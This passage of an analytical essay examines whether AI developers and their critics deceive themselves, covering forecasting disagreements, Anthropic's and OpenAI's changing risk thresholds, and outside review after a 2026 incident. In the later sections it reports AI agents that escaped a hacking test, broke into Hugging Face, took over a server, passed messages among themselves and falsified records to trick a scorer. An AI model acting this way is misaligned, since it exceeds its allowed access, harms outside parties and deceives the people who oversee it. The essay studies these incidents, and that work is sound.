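The FRI forecasters fit this description rather well. By the end, the most worried sceptic's estimate was 2% and the least worried concerned participant's was 2.4%, so any participant could predict whether an opponent's estimate would be higher or lower than their own. Each group also trusted its own kind. The 2030 question that mattered most to sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while for the concerned group it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate if those researchers had changed their minds.

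*Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012) found similar distrust in the laboratory. Participants kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They used information they saw directly but discounted information they had to infer from other people's actions, perhaps because they doubted those people's competence.

The usual reply is that reasonable people can have different priors. If Ben had started at 10%, the two alarming tests would have taken Ann to 90% and Ben only to 50%, and further discussion of the tests would not have helped. Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, model people with different priors who talk until everyone's beliefs are public and may still disagree. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* makes a different objection, that people may share a prior without knowing what it is. Ann could then no longer be sure what Ben's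 75% implies about his test.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, argues that this reply commits a forecaster to a view about where the priors came from. If Ann thinks that she and Ben got their priors by accidents of upbringing that have nothing to do with AI, she has no reason to prefer hers to his. To keep her prior, she must think it is connected to the truth in a way that his is not.

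I think the forecasters could honestly disagree. A superforecaster might say that years of having her predictions scored taught her to distrust long chains of theory. A safety researcher might say that working with AI taught him that earlier technologies are a poor guide to it. Each has a respectable reason to trust a different method, and nobody has a track record of forecasting 80 years ahead that could show who is right.

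Cowen and Hanson may still be right that most disagreements involve some vanity. They calculate that if just one person in 10,000 were free of it, two billion people having 100 long conversations each would produce about 1,000 pairs who had stopped disagreeing dishonestly, and they know of no such pairs outside cults and fan clubs. But if nearly everyone is vain about their own judgement, finding vanity in an AI developer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it doesn't show whether the developer has also let a wish for its model to be safe affect how it reads the tests. The appeal to priors doesn't settle that either, because Little showed that a wish can look exactly like a prior.

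### Signs of an honest disagreement

Failing to converge is therefore weak evidence of self-deception. The FRI project suggests some better signs, but FRI chose participants partly for being collaborative, and nobody could check that all 22 were free of wishful or fearful thinking.

Both groups could state the other side's case. When FRI asked for the best arguments on each side, the concerned participants wrote that killing everyone is very hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, as the sceptics had argued. The sceptics likewise described fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and careless competition between developers. But this sign of honest disagreement is easy to fake. A company's communications department could write a fair summary of the critics' case that the people who decide on releases never read. We learn more when a company repeatedly gets its critics'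 arguments wrong than when it summarises them well.

Participants could also say what would change their minds, and by how much. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed people in two separate incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first, but gave this only a 0.25% chance of happening. Such a low probability can be sincere. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because their possible future estimates have to average out to their present one. A developer that is honestly confident in a model will likewise name events it considers unlikely, but an insincere developer can do this too, choosing events that it knows nobody will measure. Outsiders should therefore ask how likely the developer thinks the event is, as well as how much it would change the developer's estimate.

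Even sincere people are bad at predicting their own reactions. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about escalating incidents, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on a later version, it was 17%, which was below their initial estimate of the risk. Several had also expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, but lowered them when policymakers started paying attention. A company that reacts differently from how it said it would may have an equally innocent explanation, at least the first time.

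Accepting a shared test is harder to fake, particularly if someone else runs it. Nearly all participants agreed on which way METR's finding should move them, or at least that it mattered. But a company could accept a test that it has already passed in private, or argue about the wording afterwards. "Avoid being shut down" might mean starting a spare copy when one is switched off, or the much harder task of hacking into secure computing clusters and hiding there. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but that alone doesn't answer FRI's question, because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities. Honest people could easily disagree about whether a particular finding was enough. A company's acceptance is most convincing when it agrees beforehand on the test, the judge and what it will do if it fails.

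### The critics' own motives

The five markers apply equally to people who warn about AI. A campaigner who has spent ten years predicting disaster would find it embarrassing to conclude that the danger was small. A safety researcher who concluded the same might lose a grant and perhaps most of his friends. The money involved is tiny compared with a developer's revenue, but a person's career and reputation can matter as much to him as shares do to an executive. People who were already worried may also be the most likely to take jobs in campaigning or safety research, just as optimists may be the most likely to join a developer.

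Someone in this position may welcome alarming evidence. One sign of asymmetric updating is treating every result as bad news. Suppose a critic says that a model that fails a safety test is dangerous, and that one that passes has probably recognised the test and is hiding something. If a failure raises her estimate of danger, a pass has to lower it, even if only slightly. If she thinks a pass means almost nothing, she should say so before seeing the result. FRI's concerned participants did not behave like this critic. Six became less worried during the project and none became more worried, although GPT-4 had just come out.

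They also did fairly well at stating criteria for changing their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, and to 2% if someone found a solution to the alignment problem that should work in principle. But a panel of experts chosen by the concerned team would have decided whether the solution counted. Critics would rightly object if a developer insisted on picking the judges of its own safety test.

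The project was a kind of outside review, and both groups took part willingly. Campaign groups rarely invite sceptics to examine their claims like this. One sceptic complained that the concerned side spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". Critics, too, can say different things in private and in public, for instance if a campaigner tells friends that the risk is 5% but speaks on television as though disaster were likely. FRI kept participants' names secret. This probably made it easier to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing these forecasts with what the same people say in public.

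People can also talk themselves into believing what they dread, and it often feels safer to raise a false alarm than to miss a catastrophe. That is a sensible reason to take precautions against an unlikely danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. One of FRI's sceptics argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die as to a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Someone who accepts this has less reason to exaggerate the probability, because the case for precautions doesn't depend on the larger number.

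Cowen and Hanson warn that people who look for self-deception in their opponents may pick whichever signs suit them. For example, a critic might emphasise a developer's profits, while the developer might emphasise the critic's fear. Choosing the five markers before looking at the evidence, and applying them to both sides, makes it harder to be selective.

### When motive is evidence

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. If a developer argues that its model is safe, pointing out that the developer wants to sell it does not show what is wrong with the argument. The same is true of a campaigner's argument for a pause. People often turn to motives when they can't find a flaw in an argument, and discussions of self-deception, including this one, can encourage the habit.

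Motive matters when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a careful evaluator would call 75% of safe models and 25% of dangerous ones safe. Her verdict of "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who thought a model was 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate to 25%. An evaluator who wants good news might call 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones safe. His verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so the same person should lower the estimate only to 40%.

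The second evaluator's motive weakens his evidence, but it doesn't make his reassurance evidence of danger. Even if he called every model safe, his verdict would just give us no reason to change our estimate of the risk. A critic who becomes more worried when a biased company says "safe" has therefore made a mistake, unless she expected an even stronger reassurance. The same applies to a developer that becomes more confident because campaigners it considers hysterical have warned of danger.

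If the second evaluator publishes all his test results and methods, others can judge them directly, and his motive matters much less. It still matters if he chose which tests to run or left some out, as drug companies have done. It also matters when we decide whether he should evaluate the next model, because that depends on how far we trust his judgement on evidence nobody has seen yet.

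## Risk thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in advance

If a developer announces before a test which result would change its conclusion or its decision, outsiders have to take less on trust. Otherwise the developer can pick the most reassuring measure afterwards, much as a drug company can pick which trials to publish. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on each of five independent measures, it has an 83% chance of looking safe on at least one. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the model is safe without cheating, just by finding the reassuring measure more convincing than the others.

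Anthropic and OpenAI both published risk thresholds in 2023, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have revised these documents since, so outsiders can compare the versions. Each company judges its own models against its own rules and can change those rules.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's central promise that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures cannot keep up.

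Anthropic kept the promise through the next few revisions, but made the tests behind it less definite. It lists its changes and reasons at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to argue that each model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also removed a fixed sixfold safety margin, because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the margin should be. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

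Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood that spring, still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or already had the safeguards required for models past them.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. A later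 revision added that the company might also pause in other cases.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

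Critics replied that a promise that lapses under competition was never worth much. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic answered that employees had told him so explicitly more than a dozen times. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, however, that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

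Breaking a promise is different from self-deception. Anthropic changed what it would do about a danger, not its estimate of the danger, and it openly gave competition as the reason. A self-deceiving company could have kept the promise and concluded that each new model was still below the threshold. A strict promise even gives a company a motive to do this, because admitting that a model had crossed the threshold would stop work. The new version weakens that motive, but it also makes an admission less informative, because admitting it has fewer consequences.

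Anthropic could still deceive itself with the argument about competitors. It is convenient for Anthropic to believe that the world is safer if it keeps going, and any developer could say the same about itself. Anthropic named two situations in which the argument would not apply, but the company itself decides whether it is in one of them, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

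### Where the line is and who decides

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold in May 2026, saying it wanted to track the danger more closely.

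These definitions describe a danger fairly precisely, but they don't specify what test result would show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show this. Readers of a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, therefore can't compare its test scores with a score in the policy. Anthropic's own experts write the periodic Risk Reports that assess these thresholds, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and a trust that helps oversee the company learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only when its case depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway.

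The threshold for AI-driven research does include numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The normal rate is the faster of the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

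In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, using the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

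Later estimates were also close to the threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives figures of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from a later one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After reading the report by her colleagues at METR, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

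With an interval that wide, whether Anthropic crossed the threshold depends on the burden of proof. Its estimate of 1.9 falls just short if the best estimate has to reach 2, but the threshold was clearly crossed if being unable to rule out 2 is enough. The policy doesn't specify which rule applies, and that omission matters more than whether the threshold should have been 1.8 or 2.2. Honest people could choose either rule, but a company that chooses after seeing the estimate can get the answer it prefers.

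In November Anthropic reached two different conclusions about the threshold within two days. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in an amended share prospectus, it wrote that it had determined that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, since the policy allows the company to act on what it expects. This is also sensible, because benchmark scores show a faster pace only after the research has happened. But Anthropic didn't say in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't check its forecast.

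### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. The April 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are necessary.

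In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Anthropic made much the same argument ten months later when it dropped its promise to pause.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for its next model, Astra. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named Astra the first model to reach that level. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general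 goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI then worked with experts to test Astra against a hardened browser, where a malicious web page let the model run commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to full control.

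OpenAI chose the more alarming reading of its threshold. A company that wanted to avoid that reading could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, or asked for more tests.

The framework then required OpenAI to protect against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something without permission. OpenAI had already paused some training and held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August under stricter security. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often, limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities and added monitoring that could stop the model mid-task. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without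 its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. It had defined a dangerous model well beforehand, but had not published a comparable definition of adequate safeguards. It announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its protections were good enough for release, and began releasing it two days later. The protections may have been good enough, but outsiders would find that easier to believe if OpenAI had published the standard they had to meet in August.

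Any rule that requires safeguards during development also has a timing problem. OpenAI can't know that a model is Critical until it tests the model, and by then it has already done some of the development. The rule therefore protects people only if the company tests early and often.

OpenAI had meanwhile changed its rules for research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes stronger isolation for software that models write and wider monitoring of training. Before the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security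 and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The 30-minute rule is a better criterion than most. It specifies the event, the deadline and the consequence, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It is also expensive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Its weakness is that staff must still judge what counts as conclusive while an expensive training run waits.

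Who makes such judgements at OpenAI is in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

### Four questions about a revision

Changing a safety limit can hide a growing danger, as happened with NASA's limits for O-ring damage. But a company that never changed its rules would eventually be applying guesses from 2023 to very different models. Outsiders can tell a suspicious change from a sensible one by asking whether the company made it before or after the result it affects, whether the change loosened or tightened the rule, whether the company published its reason, and whether the old rule would have blocked a release.

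| Revision | Before or after the result? | Looser or tighter? | Published reason | Would the old rule have blocked a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025: no longer defines the next level's tests early | Before its first ASL-3 model | Looser | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels | It might have delayed Claude Opus 4 until the tests existed |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system | Before any known use | Looser | Rivals may lack similar protections | No known release depended on it |
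| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer covers certain insiders | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 came out | Looser | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to catastrophe than theft | Possibly |
| Anthropic, February 2026: drops the promise to pause | Before it declared the research threshold met | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Stopping alone could make the world less safe | Not then, but it might block later models |
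| Anthropic, July 2026: narrows the research threshold | A week before the date its August report covered | Looser | Steady progress should not count as dramatic acceleration | No, since the promise to pause had gone |
| OpenAI, August 2026: wider monitoring and isolation | After the Hugging Face incident | Tighter | The incident and Astra's abilities | No, the old rules allowed more |

The May 2025 change looks worst. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a foreign state, from the attackers it had to guard against. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. When it made the change, the company probably knew that Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its ASL-3 standard, would need that standard's protections. If Anthropic could not yet stop the newly excluded insiders, the old rule would have delayed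 the release of Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's reasoning for the change was sound enough. The danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and one jailbreak that worked everywhere was more likely to cause that than a theft by an employee. But Anthropic could have made the same argument seven months earlier, when it defined the relevant attackers. Making the change eight days before release is more probable if the old rule was an obstacle to release. Honest people also tend to read a rule closely only when it is about to apply to them, so the timing is some evidence of self-deception, but not strong evidence.

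The July 2026 revision is less suspicious than its date suggests. Under it, Anthropic does not count the research threshold as crossed if progress stays steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Suppose the old wording had counted only the part of the speed-up that AI caused. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is further below 2 than the overall figure of 1.9. So unless the pace would have fallen without AI, the narrower wording probably did not help Anthropic avoid an awkward conclusion in August.

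### Were the early rules just badly written?

The innocent explanation for most of these changes is that the companies wrote their first rules for models that didn't exist yet, then learned more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a field with no stable scientific consensus, in which technology changes quickly and most standards predate general-purpose AI. Some of Anthropic's early rules do look clumsy. For example, it required a full assessment every three months, then found that its teams were rushing from one round of tests to the next instead of improving the tests.

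If rules are merely clumsy, though, the company should find some too strict and others too lenient. Anthropic has instead mostly loosened the rules that could stop a release and mostly tightened the ones about reporting and review. There are exceptions in both directions. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and in July 2026 it stopped promising all its regular staff the fully unredacted Risk Reports, which now go to at least 200 employees. A company that had started out too cautious would show the same pattern as it learned, so this is only modest evidence of motivated reasoning.

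The science is sometimes mature enough for a clear criterion. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It said that it would compare the two sets of findings. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, after testing its system against bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had said beforehand what it would compare. A goal like this is easier to write than a threshold for catastrophe, and missing it would not have stopped a release. Even so, it suggests that Anthropic could be more specific about some of its danger thresholds than it has been.

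### What an admission is worth

A self-deceived company should rarely find that its own model has crossed a danger threshold, particularly when the wording leaves room to deny it. OpenAI could have disputed what counts as "many" systems, and Anthropic could have cited estimates below 2. Both declared a crossing anyway, which is evidence against self-deception on that question. In its November filing, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The admission suggests candor, but it also makes Anthropic's earlier findings that it was below the threshold less reliable.

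These admissions are weaker evidence because they could also serve as advertising. The thresholds measure how capable a model is, and capability is what the companies sell. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and then said that it had reached the Critical level. Anthropic told potential investors that AI was speeding up its research, which may frighten some of them and attract others. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, and METR had said publicly five days earlier that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold in July. An announcement that a model had harmful goals would be stronger evidence, because it would be much harder to suspect the developer of advertising.

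A company can be scrupulous in judging whether a model is dangerous and still deceive itself about whether the safeguards work. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra was dangerous without safeguards, the model's safety depended on whether they worked, and OpenAI had far more room to believe what suited it on that question.

Both companies may soon change their rules again. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and does not appear to have published the new version by early November. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops its models. Both companies have already declared that they crossed their thresholds, so outsiders can compare any revision with the rules in force at the time. At the research threshold,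 Anthropic's present policy calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of all critical AI development, and an external review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. If the next version drops one of these before Anthropic has done it, the company will have loosened a rule just as it began to apply.

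## Outside review of AI developers after the 2026 incidents

A developer that writes its own thresholds and judges its own models can still let outsiders check its work. Reluctance to do so may be a sign of self-deception, because people protecting a belief tend to avoid anyone who might challenge it. But a self-deceived company sincerely expects a review to go well, whereas a lying company knows what reviewers would find and has more reason to keep them out. Self-deception is therefore more likely to show in the questions a company leaves out of a review than in a refusal to be reviewed.

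### Who reported the Hugging Face attack

During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, private code and some data while trying to pass the test.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
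| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal server, rebuilt its defences and resumed the tests | The maker of the server software learned of the flaw |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know about the break-in | Hugging Face cut off the attackers |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI system |
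| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents | Hugging Face learned that they were probably OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI prepared its announcement | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

Most of the middle column comes from OpenAI's 26 August technical report, in which the company conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

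The staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July takeover did not understand that this was happening or why it mattered. NASA's senior managers likewise missed warnings that their own engineers had written down. The June decision could still have been innocent, because a hacking test naturally sets off security alerts and one more may have seemed weak evidence of anything unusual.

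OpenAI's message of 17 July suggests that it didn't suspect its own models, because a company that knew it was responsible would have taken a risk by drawing attention to itself. Yet Hugging Face had just blamed an autonomous AI system, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had found its own agents in control of a server. Those facts might have prompted someone at OpenAI to check for a link, but the company made the connection only after a separate alert.

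Once it had, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. This was quick, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI before long.

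OpenAI learned in August of the access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. Working out what happened and whom to tell takes time, and lawyers may want to see the facts first. But if the government had not noticed the access, OpenAI was freer to delay than it had been in July, so its behaviour is better evidence of its habits. Such delays would be much easier to judge if OpenAI published a deadline for notifying the owner of an affected system, as it could, since it already has a 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity.

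### What OpenAI let the reviewers examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved, and the three organizations reached an agreement on 29 July. Two people from METR and one from Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the agreement.

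METR had published its own ideas about such investigations the day before the agreement. The Decoder reports that METR wanted companies to log these incidents and investigate the worst ones, asking what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training had produced them. OpenAI accepted six questions close to METR's, including what the agents did, what reasoning they gave and whether they tried to hide it. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers also considered whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. This was a fair question because some of the test's tasks were impossible, but the answer was also likely to shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

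The agreement left out three of the questions METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had led to the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. The review covered only 26 June to 13 July, so it omitted the signs in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had sensible reasons for these dates. It said a model first gained administrator access to the server on 26 June, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. But the reviewers had no mandate to check whether the access had in fact begun on 26 June.

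OpenAI gave the outside reviewers more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the reviewers pointed out that the set was incomplete, it invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, some of which they already had. The reviewers tested the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one, and concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. A company trying to avoid scrutiny would probably not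 have supplied the additional transcripts.

The extra visits also let the reviewers correct a mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, for a stage of the agents' project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Even with six days they had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They gave much of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

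OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The reviewers' private report had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. The reviewers were free to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they reported that it had not, except where noted. They also disclosed that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

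### Where the accounts differ

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face for answers to the test. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. The reviewers found that within hours of meeting one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the scoring program into accepting those answers as honestly earned.

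The two accounts overlap, since OpenAI also wrote that many agents kept attacking after they had the answer because they feared the scorer would reject it. The difference in emphasis matters because looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating, while the agents in METR's account also put great effort into falsifying the record of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. OpenAI's emphasis was more comfortable for a developer, but people who read thousands of pages of muddled reasoning could easily disagree about the main motive.

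Other findings helped OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. He also estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, which supports OpenAI's statement that an unreleased research model was mostly responsible. This distinction matters commercially because OpenAI sells Sol.

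The review also made the scale of the attack clearer. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that only one or two agents were earlier believed to be involved. OpenAI had, however, disclosed that the agents worked together. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company described their message board at a security conference on 5 August, but that its own report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

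The METR and Redwood report came out on the same day as OpenAI's but does not confirm it. METR and Redwood hadn't seen OpenAI's report, had no mandate to check it, and took nearly all their evidence from OpenAI. Hugging Face's evidence is more independent because it came from the company's own records, which OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face reconstructed over 17,000 recorded events from its systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and published a technical account four weeks before OpenAI did. Few failures inside an AI company will leave an outside victim with such good logs.

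### What makes a review informative

How much a clean report should reassure us depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a problem if there was one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious weakness, which is equally likely to be in any of four areas. A reviewer who examines the right area has an 80% chance of finding it, and never reports a weakness that isn't there. If she examines all four areas and finds nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to 17%. If she examines one area chosen at random and finds nothing, the estimate should fall only to 44%. If the company steers her towards an area it knows to be sound, the estimate should stay at 50%.

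A self-deceived company may steer a review this way without meaning to. It will naturally want to show visitors the work it is proudest of, and may see questions about anything else as a distraction. That is a good reason to let reviewers set the scope, or at least publish what they asked for and did not get. At OpenAI, anyone could see that difference by comparing METR's earlier proposal with the seven questions in the agreement.

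Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only this level. The second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information and an examination of the whole company. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think nobody can yet carry out third- or fourth-level audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from greater demand for audits. Their scale still helps readers avoid treating every outside review as equally thorough.

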